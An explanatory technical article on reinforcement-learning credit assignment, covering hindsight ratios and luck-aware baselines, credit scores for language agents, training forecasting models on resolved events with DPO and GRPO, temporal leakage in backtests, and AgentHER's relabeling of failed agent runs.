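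The ratio is above 1 if the action made s′ more likely, below 1 if it made s′ less likely, and 1 if it made no difference. To estimate an action's value, the method multiplies each later reward by this ratio and averages over all runs, including those in which the agent took a different action.

In the example with success rates of 90% and 60%, the ratios for success are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Multiplying them by the overall success rate of 75% gives back 90% and 60%, so an agent that learns from these values can choose the better action directly. Rewards that the action didn't affect also drop out of the comparison between actions, which reduces noise.

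A lucky run still receives high credit, however. If the agent tries the gamble and the safe action equally often, every win of 10 followed a gamble, so the ratio for a win is 1/0.5 = 2 and the gamble receives a credit of 2 × 10 = 20 for a single win. The estimate is correct only because the data also include the losses, each of which gives the gamble a credit of −10. In 100 runs, the agent will on average win 5 gambles and lose 45, and (5 × 20 − 45 × 10)/100 = −3.5. The ratio measures whether an action made an outcome more likely, and gambling does make winning more likely. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) therefore describes such methods as only a partial answer to the problem of telling skill from luck.

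### A baseline that accounts for luck

In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) try to remove the effect of luck from individual runs. They illustrate the problem by asking what Alice should learn from winning a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal.

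Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, make each action more likely in proportion to the result minus a *baseline*, the result the agent could have expected. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Alice had no idea how good Megan was, her baseline is 0. A win then gives all her actions a credit of +1, including her mistakes. But by the end of the game she knows how good Megan is. Suppose a team with Megan wins 90% of its games, for an average result of 0.8. With 0.8 as the baseline, a win gives Alice's actions a credit of only 0.2, and a loss gives them −1.8.

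The baseline may use information that became known later if, given the situation in which the agent acted, that information is independent of the action it chose. The policy gradient multiplies the baseline by a term that averages to zero over the agent's possible actions. Under this condition, the product also averages to zero, so the baseline doesn't change what the agent learns on average. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the credit then varies no more than it would with an ordinary baseline. Megan's ability is privileged information, but training uses it only to judge the result, whereas a teacher who has seen the solution would tell the policy what to do.

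*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who bets that a die will land on six and loses. A baseline could safely include the number rolled, which doesn't depend on the bet, but not whether the bet lost, since a different bet might have won. A baseline that included the final result would always equal that result, so every action would get zero credit and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this "learned helplessness".

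Developers often can't list the lucky factors in advance, so the method trains a network to extract them from the rest of the run. The network's output must help predict the result, but training penalizes the network if a second network can use that output to guess the agent's action. ESPER does the opposite, using labels that can depend on the agent's actions but not on chance.

In one test, an agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and use the key to open a door in the last for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10 at random, so luck could change the total by up to 90 points. A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The new method learned much faster, and it also beat two versions of hindsight credit assignment. But its performance dropped in a different task with very little noise. The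 extracted information still depended partly on the action, so the agent attributed some of its own effects to chance.

### Credit scores for language agents

Language agents often take many steps before they receive a single reward, and GRPO, the group-comparison method from the robot experiments, gives every step in a run the same credit. Luck can have a large effect on that credit even in a deterministic environment because, as Mesnard and colleagues point out, the agent's own later choices count as chance when we assess how much credit an earlier action deserves. For example, an agent may search well and then answer carelessly, or answer well after a useless search.

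*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the hindsight probability by adding the outcome to the model's prompt and measuring how likely the action becomes. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, add the comparison with the original prompt. After a run ends, their method computes the probability of each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that makes the run's final observation the goal. Both figures are averages per token (a word or piece of a word), so that long actions don't automatically score lower. If u is the second figure divided by the first, the score is

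ρ = u / (average u in the run), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

target = ρ × 0.6^(steps remaining) × final reward

For an action two steps before a final reward of 1, the target is 0.36 without the hindsight factor and between 0.288 and 0.432 with it. One extra step of delay cuts the target by 40%, more than lowering the factor from its maximum to its minimum does. If the final reward is 0, every target in the run is 0, regardless of the hindsight scores.

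RELACE averages each step's target with the next step's target, then compares the result with those for other actions taken in nearly identical situations. Actions with above-average targets receive extra credit on top of the run's ordinary GRPO credit, while those with below-average targets lose credit only if the run failed.

With a small language model, RELACE succeeded on 96.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, compared with 92.7% for the best rival method and 77.9% for GRPO. In WebShop, the success rates were 79.4%, 78.7% and 71.4%. The WebShop lead over the best rival is well within the variation between runs, and the rivals' figures come from other papers. RELACE also discounted delayed rewards much more steeply than the method it most resembles (0.6 per step instead of 0.95), which may account for part of its advantage. An ablation gives more direct evidence that the ratio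 helps, since WebShop success fell from 79.4% to 75.8% without the division by the original probability.

None of this separates an action's influence from luck. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their scores as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". The ratio is only a language model's estimate of which actions fit the ending, and even an exact ratio would favor a gamble that won. The comparison with similar situations helps more because it includes runs in which the same action failed. But successful runs can't lose this extra credit, so an action that usually fails isn't corrected when it happens to work.

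*GraphHCA* (2026) replaces the model's guess with an exact formula, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success after the action to the chance before it. The formula assumes that each action has only one possible result. If an agent with a 10% chance of success took a gamble and won, it would credit the gamble with a tenfold improvement.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, use the identity differently. They start from the fact that an action's share of successful runs, divided by its share of all runs, is proportional to its value. For language agents this ratio is very noisy, because the same request can take countless forms and each exact wording is rare. Their method therefore converts every step, meaning a situation and the action taken in it, into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. It then finds the function v that makes

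(average v over steps in successful runs) − (average v over all steps)

as large as possible, under the rule that v can't differ between two steps by more than the distance between them. The step's score is v minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. In the experiments, the final credit was two-thirds the run's GRPO credit and one-third this score.

Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one that uses successes from current runs and one that uses a fixed set collected beforehand. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a smaller model averaged 37.5% with the first version and 39.2% with the second, compared with 34.7% for GRPO. A larger model averaged about 44% with either version, compared with 39.5% for GRPO. The researchers tested checkpoints throughout training and reported the best test result, which tends to inflate the figures. Still, a model trained on the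 step scores without outcome rewards did almost as well as one trained normally, so the scores do contain useful information.

These scores measure how typical a step is of successful runs, not whether it caused the success. In one example from the paper, two useful searches scored 0.424 and 0.218, while the final message, which gave the correct answer, scored −0.472. Grouping similar steps averages out some luck but, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, also adds bias. The fixed set may add more bias, because it contains eight successful runs for each question no matter how many attempts they took. If the model could only guess at a question, all eight would be lucky guesses, and they would count as much as eight well-researched answers.

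According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, a stronger causal claim requires either well-justified assumptions or a return to the same point in the environment to try different actions. For the gamble that pays 10 or loses 5, ten such reruns would usually be enough. The chance that their average beats the safe payoff of 1 is less than 2 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single try. However, someone has to be able to restore the environment and run the extra attempts, which RELACE and *From Outcomes to Actions* were designed to avoid.

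## Forecasts ranked by what actually happened

Rerunning a decision averages out its luck, but a real event such as an election can't be rerun, so a question about it resolves only once, to yes or no. Developers still value these results as training data because there are thousands of them and no human has to judge them. One way to use them is to have a model make two forecasts and mark the one closer to the outcome as chosen.

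### Two forecasts and one result

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) took questions from Polymarket, where people bet on questions such as "Will Modi win reelection?" They used two language models with 14 billion parameters each, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The models read a summary of news gathered 14 days before a question resolved, reasoned about it and gave a probability. The models then tried again, up to four times, until they produced a different probability. This gave two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions.

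The forecast nearer the outcome, together with its reasoning, became the chosen response, and the other became the rejected one. If the event did not happen, for example, a forecast of 4% beat a forecast of 8%. The researchers trained the models on these pairs with DPO. As a control, they trained other copies on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels, since a model might improve just from training on the news in the prompts.

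All versions were tested on 2,300 later questions. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Model | Training | Mean Brier score | Questions scoring below 0.05 | Questions scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | None | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4 | Random labels | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4 | Outcome labels | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |
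| DeepSeek-R1 14B | None | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Random labels | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Outcome labels | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |

Training on outcomes brought both models level with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, which scored 0.196. Training on random labels helped little or not at all, so most of the improvement came from the outcomes. The last two columns show that very low and very high scores both became more common. A score below 0.05 requires a forecast within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means the forecast missed by more than 70.

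### Why the nearer forecast can be the worse one

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that an event will happen, and the model's two forecasts are 70% and 95%. The higher forecast is nearer whenever the event happens, so it wins 70% of the time. But its expected Brier score is worse:

forecast of 0.95: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725

forecast of 0.70: 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21

Of any two forecasts, however far apart, the higher one wins if the event happens and the lower one wins if it doesn't. The labels therefore show which side of 50% the true chance is on, and roughly how far from 50% it is, but they never show that a forecast is too extreme. The gamble that usually wins a little and sometimes loses a lot has the same problem.

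DPO can turn this preference into near certainty. With β = 0.1, the value Turtel and colleagues used, the loss for these two forecasts is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of answering 95% by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. This can also happen with three options. Suppose a model answers 45%, 70% or 95% equally often, and the pairs cover all three combinations equally. In each pair the higher forecast wins 70% of the time, a pattern that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce exactly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO still has a single best policy in such cases. Here, that policy answers 95% about 99.7% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.272, compared with 0.252 before training and 0.21 for a model that always answers 70%.

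Turtel and colleagues write that the squared error in the Brier score "naturally mitigates overconfidence by penalizing large deviations more heavily". That is true of the score, but the heavier penalty doesn't affect their ranking. They rank forecasts by distance from the outcome, and squaring two distances doesn't change which is larger. In the example, the 95% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.0875 when the event happens and worse by 0.4125 when it doesn't, but the preference pairs record either difference as one win.

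A developer could keep the pairs and weight each one by the gap between the two Brier scores. The expected weight in favor of the 95% forecast would then be 0.7 × 0.0875, or about 0.06. The expected weight in favor of the 70% forecast, which is the better one, would be 0.3 × 0.4125, or about 0.12, twice as much.

### Why accuracy improved anyway

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

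q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Moving a forecast toward 0% or 100% lowers the expected score whenever it brings the forecast closer to q. If an event is 95% likely, moving from 80% to 97% cuts the expected score from 0.070 to 0.048. Moving from 60% to 90% lowers the expected score for any event more than 75% likely.

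Many Polymarket questions probably do have lopsided odds. On a later sample of 1,265 of them, the market's prices scored 0.151, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster would score if every event were about 80% likely to go one way. Models that scored 0.21 or 0.22 may well have been too cautious on such questions. If so, a ranking that rewards bolder forecasts would improve them. The pairs also favor reasoning that led to a forecast on the correct side of 50%, which is useful in itself.

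The test results suggest that much of the new confidence was justified. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of questions scoring below 0.05 rose by 9.6 percentage points, while the share scoring above 0.5 rose by 1.0. For Phi-4, the ratio between the two increases was similar, about nine to one.

The shift toward extremes matches the derivation's prediction, but it doesn't prove that the ranking made the models overconfident. A model that had become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones would shift the same way. Checking how often events given a 95% chance happened would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such measure of calibration.

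### Rewards that favor honest probabilities

The alternative to ranking forecasts is to give each one a numerical reward, but some reward formulas teach a model to misstate probabilities. If the reward were the negative of the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), then for an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% would receive an average reward of −0.42 and a forecast of 100% would receive −0.30, which is higher. A model trained on that reward would learn to answer 0% or 100%.

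A *strictly proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score only when the forecaster reports the true probability. Examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred. Under either rule, an overconfident forecast can beat an honest one on a single question, but it loses in the long run because its occasional large penalties outweigh its frequent small gains.

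GRPO, the method that compares each answer with others in its group, can preserve this property. Take a group of two forecasts, 70% and 95%, for an event with a 70% chance of happening, and use the negative Brier score as the reward. If the event happens, the 95% forecast earns 0.044 more than the group's average. If not, it earns 0.206 less. Its average credit is 0.7 × 0.044 − 0.3 × 0.206, or about −0.03, so training makes the 95% forecast less likely. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that subtracting the group's average leaves the expected credit proportional to its true value.

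### How normalization brings the ranking back

Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the size of training updates similar across questions. In a group of two, this division removes the size of the gap between the rewards. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example in which rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 become normalized credits of +1 and −1. Any other two unequal rewards would give the same result. The forecast of 95% now receives +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4. Even though the developer chose a proper scoring rule, the algorithm turns it back into a ranking by which forecast was nearer to the outcome.

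Larger groups keep some information about the size of reward differences, but dividing by the standard deviation still treats the two outcomes differently. When a model's forecasts cluster around 70%, raising one of them by a percentage point raises its Brier reward by about 0.006 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. The rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks them more in the cases that should teach the model not to be overconfident.

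*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that the normalized reward favors in place of the true one. For large groups, the derivation divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome (plus a small constant), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the true probability is 70% and forecasts cluster around it, the results for the two outcomes are in the ratio 0.7/0.3 to 0.3/0.7, which gives a target of 84.5% instead of 70%.

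The target then moves as the model follows it. For a tight cluster of forecasts around p, and ignoring the small constant,

odds of the target = odds of the true chance × odds of p

Once the forecasts reach 84.5%, the target rises to 92.7%, and it keeps rising toward certainty. No forecast between 0% and 100% is stable unless the true chance is exactly 50%. The logarithmic score gives the same formula.

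Bereket and Leskovec observed this behavior in a small simulation. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model to state the rate as a number from 1% to 99%. The reward was the logarithmic score. After training with standard GRPO, the model answered 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. They measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten ranges and averaging the gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies. The error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. The algorithms PPO and RLOO, which do not divide, also stayed well calibrated.

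Accuracy was 75% in every case because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

Their second test used real experiments. A language model with 4 billion parameters predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. Standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.292, compared with 0.036 without the division. The researchers measured the 0.292 late in training, long after the model's validation score had begun to fall, because they wanted to see where its predictions would settle. Stopping when the validation score peaked would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

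Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained DeepSeek-R1 14B on Polymarket questions with the negative Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they removed the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Some of these extreme forecasts were clearly wrong, though extreme forecasts can be right. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model called the probability "extremely low, almost zero" and answered exactly 0.

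Removing the division sometimes made the model switch between Chinese and English or write gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text. A version trained with these penalties on a larger set of questions gave extreme forecasts 13.1% of the time. It had a Brier score of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 before training. The same paper also tested DPO on the original questions. ReMax, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide, had the best Brier score and calibration of the methods trained on those questions.

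The bias can take forms other than overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that, for questions with more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score worsened as training went on, whichever served as the reward, and accuracy hardly changed.

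### Single outcomes or known probabilities

Even an unbiased method learns from noisy labels, because an event with a 70% chance appears in the data as 0 or 1, not 0.7. Estimating that probability to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error) takes around 84 comparable events, while a single example labeled 0.7 would give it exactly.

In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured how much this noise harmed training. Levy took grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One copy of a small language model received more reward the closer its response was to the true answer. For a second copy, Levy replaced each answer with a single weighted coin flip, so a problem whose answer was 40 had a 40% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. A third copy received rewards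 only for using the right format.

After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers solved about 75% of the arithmetic problems. The one trained on single coin-flip outcomes averaged about 65%, slightly worse than the 67.5% of the copy rewarded only for format.

However, Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing that term and says that keeping it weakens the outcome-based results. The objection is serious because the division would push the model toward 0 on a problem whose answer is 40. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of noisy labels from the effect of a biased algorithm.

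Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved, letting them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise in the outcomes. The division pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it does not readily explain this result.

Levy had more success using Polymarket prices as labels instead of outcomes. A price reflects what traders knew at the time, so a lucky result can't distort it. After one pass through 512 markets, the fine-tuned models matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, did. But a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes, and the method needs markets with enough traders to set sensible prices.

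*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) shows that single outcomes can be enough. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, ten times as many examples as in Levy's test. The model made four forecasts per question from articles published before a cutoff date. Once the outcome was known, each forecast's logarithmic score served as its reward. The researchers subtracted the group's average from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

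On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so averaging out the model's randomness doesn't explain the gain. All the test forecasts were dated after the training period.

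This is good evidence that proper scoring of outcomes works, but the starting score of 0.247 was barely better than always answering 50%. The paper also doesn't compare its reward with ranked pairs on the same questions, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the scoring rule.

In the later paper *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) started from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and trained it on 7,076 questions with five different proper scoring rules. The Brier reward improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204, so the model had learned more than how often events occur. The logarithmic reward gave a similar Brier score and a lower calibration error of 0.043.

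The worst of the five rules puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50% and left the calibration error at 0.095. It is as proper as the others, but it scores forecasts of, say, 5% and 15% almost the same, so it gives a model little to learn from in that range. Under a proper rule, the honest forecast scores best on average, but a limited amount of training may not find it.

Scoring only the final number also leaves the reasoning unchecked. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single realized outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalizes it. If a bad argument leads to a confident forecast that happens to come true, training reinforces both the argument and the forecast.

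### News from after the forecast date

All these methods assume that the model sees only what a forecaster could have known at the time. *Temporal leakage* is later information that reaches the model anyway. It can come from the model's memory, because a model asked about an event from before its training cutoff may recall the result (*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026). It can also come from the prompt, which is harder to control.

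In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the usual safeguard, which is to filter search results by date. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages dated before the question opened, then used a language model to check the results for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

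One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database first published in 2017, which had since been updated to list launches through 2023. It also returned an article from 2016 whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

On 93 questions, a model given only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, and the same model given pages with strong clues scored 0.108. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and they removed the clean pages in the second condition. An ordinary search returns both kinds of page, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

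Leakage in a test inflates a model's score, but leakage in training can make the model itself worse, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of all events happen, and a search engine returns a certain kind of article for 90% of those that did and 10% of those that did not, because later interest in an event raised the article's ranking. Training with a proper scoring rule will lead the model to answer 90% when it sees such an article. In real use, the outcome is still in the future and can't have affected the ranking, so the article is uninformative and the right answer is 50%. The model's expected Brier score is then 0.25 + 0.4² = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

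Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a possible example of this kind of ranking in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A filter for later facts would miss this, because each page could be authentic.

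The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, then using the question in a 2025 test because it had resolved by then. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Forecast dates can reveal answers too. A question about whether a minister will resign by December 31 can resolve in October only if the minister resigns. If a developer sets each forecast date two weeks before resolution, the model can infer from a September date and a December deadline that the answer is yes. The February 2025 experiment gathered its news 14 days before resolution, so it may have had this problem.

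The May 2025 experiment avoided it by choosing a random date between a question's opening and its scheduled close. It also used another model to flag news that gave away later events, but it removed the affected questions only from the test set. Any leaks in the training prompts therefore remained, although a clean test would at least measure any damage they did. *Future-as-Label* relied on publishers' dates for their articles, which can be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

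Searching only an archive of dated copies is safer than filtering the live web. Ye and colleagues used such an archive, and their model learned both to search it and to forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead put several layers of filters on web searches, and they report that training improved calibration by 30–40%.

### Repeated passes over the same events

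Language models often train on the same data several times. When the data are resolved events, the model can raise its reward on a second pass by remembering what happened, without forecasting any better. Turtel and colleagues reported in a May 2025 paper that repeated passes led to severe overfitting because the model "learns the future". They therefore showed the model each question only once, in date order.

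Their February experiment used four or five passes of DPO. Its test questions came later than its training questions, so the models could not have memorized the answers, but they could have learned facts that helped. The training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, a period that included the US presidential election, and one test question was whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would attend the inauguration. The control doesn't rule this out, because the copies trained on random labels were given the same news but not the true results. The advantage was probably small, because the test prompts included recent news.

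A single pass doesn't remove the problem entirely. Paleka and colleagues note that a model that has just learned who won an election has an unfair advantage on a question about who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but each update still trains the model on events up to almost the day of the next forecast, so it mostly practices forecasting a short way ahead.

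Outcomes from the same period are also correlated. Hundreds of questions about 2025 may depend on who won the 2024 election, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who simply assumed one winner would do either very well or very badly on all of them. A proper scoring rule penalizes that strategy on average, but a dataset from one period contains only one of the two election results, so a correct guess is rewarded on every question. Adding more questions from the same months would not correct this, but adding questions from periods with other elections could.

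## Failed agent runs given new instructions

When a language agent fails a task, a developer can change the instruction to match what the agent did. AgentHER, by Ding, applies the goal relabeling used for robots to agents that browse websites and call online tools. Ding estimates that training only on successes discards 60–75% of an agent's runs.

### From a failed search to a training example

In one of Ding's examples, a user asks an agent to find copper wire for under $5 per kilogram. The agent searches seven suppliers and returns MicroMetals at $5.30. It has missed the price cap but carried out a complete price comparison. AgentHER turns runs like this into training data in four stages.

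The first stage classifies the failure as one of six types: an incomplete run, a broken constraint (as in the copper search), a wrong result, a tool error, an invented observation, or a run that went off topic. It also gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for worse errors. The pipeline discards runs that crashed without producing anything and runs weighted below 0.3, such as those with invented observations.

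The second stage lists what the agent achieved and the facts it found, using only the record. For the copper search, these would be the suppliers and their prices.

In the third stage, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a new instruction that the run satisfies and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The instruction must sound like a real request, match the original in difficulty, contain no claims the run doesn't support, and not refer to the original. "Compare copper wire prices across suppliers and report the best offer" would probably meet these requirements. If the rating is at least 0.5, a second model from a different family, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the run against the new instruction, and its rating must also be at least 0.5. The pipeline makes up to three attempts per run.

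The last stage formats the result both as a preference pair and as an example to imitate, in which the agent's original reasoning and actions come after the new instruction. Processing 3,000 failed runs costs about $3.

### One run under two instructions

A normal preference pair has one prompt and two responses. AgentHER's has two prompts and one response. The run under its new instruction is the chosen example, and the same run under its original instruction is the rejected one. If τ is the run, g the original instruction and g′ the new one, the loss for a pair is

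loss = −w log σ( β log(π(τ | g′)/π₀(τ | g′)) − β log(π(τ | g)/π₀(τ | g)) )

where w is the weight from the first stage and β is 0.1. The formula looks like the DPO loss with instructions in place of responses, and the first version of Ding's paper describes it as the same derivation applied to goals. However, one step of that derivation fails.

DPO can drop the term β log Z(x) from its loss only because both responses share a prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes Z out as a sum over every possible response:

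Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

With two prompts, subtracting one score from the other gives

r(g′, τ) − r(g, τ) = (the quantity inside σ) + β log Z(g′) − β log Z(g)

The last two terms cancel only if both instructions have the same Z. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that a method trained on single responses has to learn the Z term, because nothing cancels it. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), which proposes a way to compare responses across prompts, lists the need for a shared prompt as a limitation of DPO. AgentHER's loss leaves the Z term out.

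The missing term can be almost as large as the difference in reward. Suppose a run earns 1 if it satisfies its instruction and 0 otherwise, and no supplier sells copper wire for under $5. Every response to the original instruction then earns 0, so Z(g) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the untrained model already does the price comparison correctly 90% of the time, Z(g′) is 0.1 + 0.9 × e¹⁰, or about 19,800, and β log Z(g′) is about 0.99. The run's reward is higher by 1 under the new instruction, but 0.99 of that reflects how easy the new instruction is. The optimal policy under DPO's objective would make the run only a ninth more likely under the new instruction and leave its probability under the original unchanged, but AgentHER's loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart.

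These pairs teach the model which instruction goes with which run, not which of two behaviors is better. Say the model gives the copper search a probability of 2% under either instruction. Training could raise this to 4% under the new instruction and lower it to 1% under the original. It could also leave it at 2% under the new instruction and lower it to 0.5% under the original. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second case the model is no more likely to compare prices when asked, only less likely to search seven suppliers when asked for wire under $5.

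That search was a sensible response to the original request. If no supplier meets the cap, the agent can only find that out by checking them, and it should then tell the user that the best offer is $5.30. A pair that compared behaviors would keep the original instruction, with a run that ends in that honest report as the chosen response and a run that presents MicroMetals as a match as the rejected one. AgentHER's pair contains no better alternative, so training on it lowers the probability of the whole run, including the correct steps.

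### Results on unseen web tasks

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated shopping, forum, code-hosting, map and encyclopedia sites. The training data came from 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, performed on 200 tasks kept out of training.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
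| Failed runs with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random instructions | 20.4% |
| AgentHER without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| AgentHER without DPO | 24.0% |
| AgentHER with one judge | 25.7% |
| AgentHER in full | 26.5% |

The full method beat training on successes alone by 8.7 percentage points. It also beat Song and colleagues' method, which ranks runs under a shared instruction and scored 21.0%. The same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on WebArena data and tested on ToolBench, a separate set of tasks that require calling online tools. It completed 66.6% of those tasks with AgentHER and 57.1% with successes only, a difference that familiarity with WebArena's pages can't explain.

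Training on failed runs paired with random instructions also beat training on successes alone, by 2.6 points. So perhaps 30% of the gain from relabeling comes from extra examples of how to operate a website, whether or not the instruction fits the run. The other 70% depends on the instruction fitting the run, which is good evidence that relabeling itself helps.

The contribution of the preference pairs is less certain. Removing DPO lowered the success rate by 2.5 points, or five tasks out of 200. A success rate of 26.5% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of tasks alone, although comparisons on the same tasks are somewhat more precise. The result suggests that linking instructions to runs helps somewhat, but it can't show whether pairs with a shared instruction would have helped more.

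To check the labels, three doctoral students reviewed 200 relabeled runs from each benchmark. They saw the run and the new instruction, but not the original instruction or the reason for the failure. They rated 5.9% of the labels invalid when one judge had accepted them and 2.9% when both had. In the first version of the paper, removing the confidence filter raised the share of invalid labels to 14.8%.

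One of the paper's examples appears to contain an error that both judges missed. A user asked an agent to list any open issues on a software project that had not been updated for 30 days. The site returned 11 open issues, and a filter for recent updates returned eight. The agent concluded that there were "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found", although that leaves three of the 11 that were not recent. AgentHER's new instruction asked for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the site had returned 11 issues with those details. But the agent's answer mentioned only eight issues and listed none of them, so it fails both the original instruction and the new one. If there had been no stale issues, the answer would have been correct for the original request, and the preference pair would have wrongly marked it as rejected.

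### Training on goals the agent already reaches

Relabeling changes which tasks the agent practices. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Planner*, describe this as a change in the training objective. The developer wants a policy with a high average reward over goals z drawn from p(z), the mix of tasks that people need done. After relabeling, the goals come from q(z), the mix of things the agent's runs happened to achieve:

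intended objective: maximize the average of R(run, z), with z drawn from p

objective after relabeling: maximize the average of R(run, z), with z drawn from q

A policy that receives the goal as an input and does as well as possible on every goal is the best one for any mix of goals. The second policy therefore need not do worse than the ideal one on the intended tasks, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it must. The shift in goals matters when the model has too little capacity or data to master every goal, or when some goals never appear in q. Yang and colleagues do note that the problem is worse when samples are scarce.

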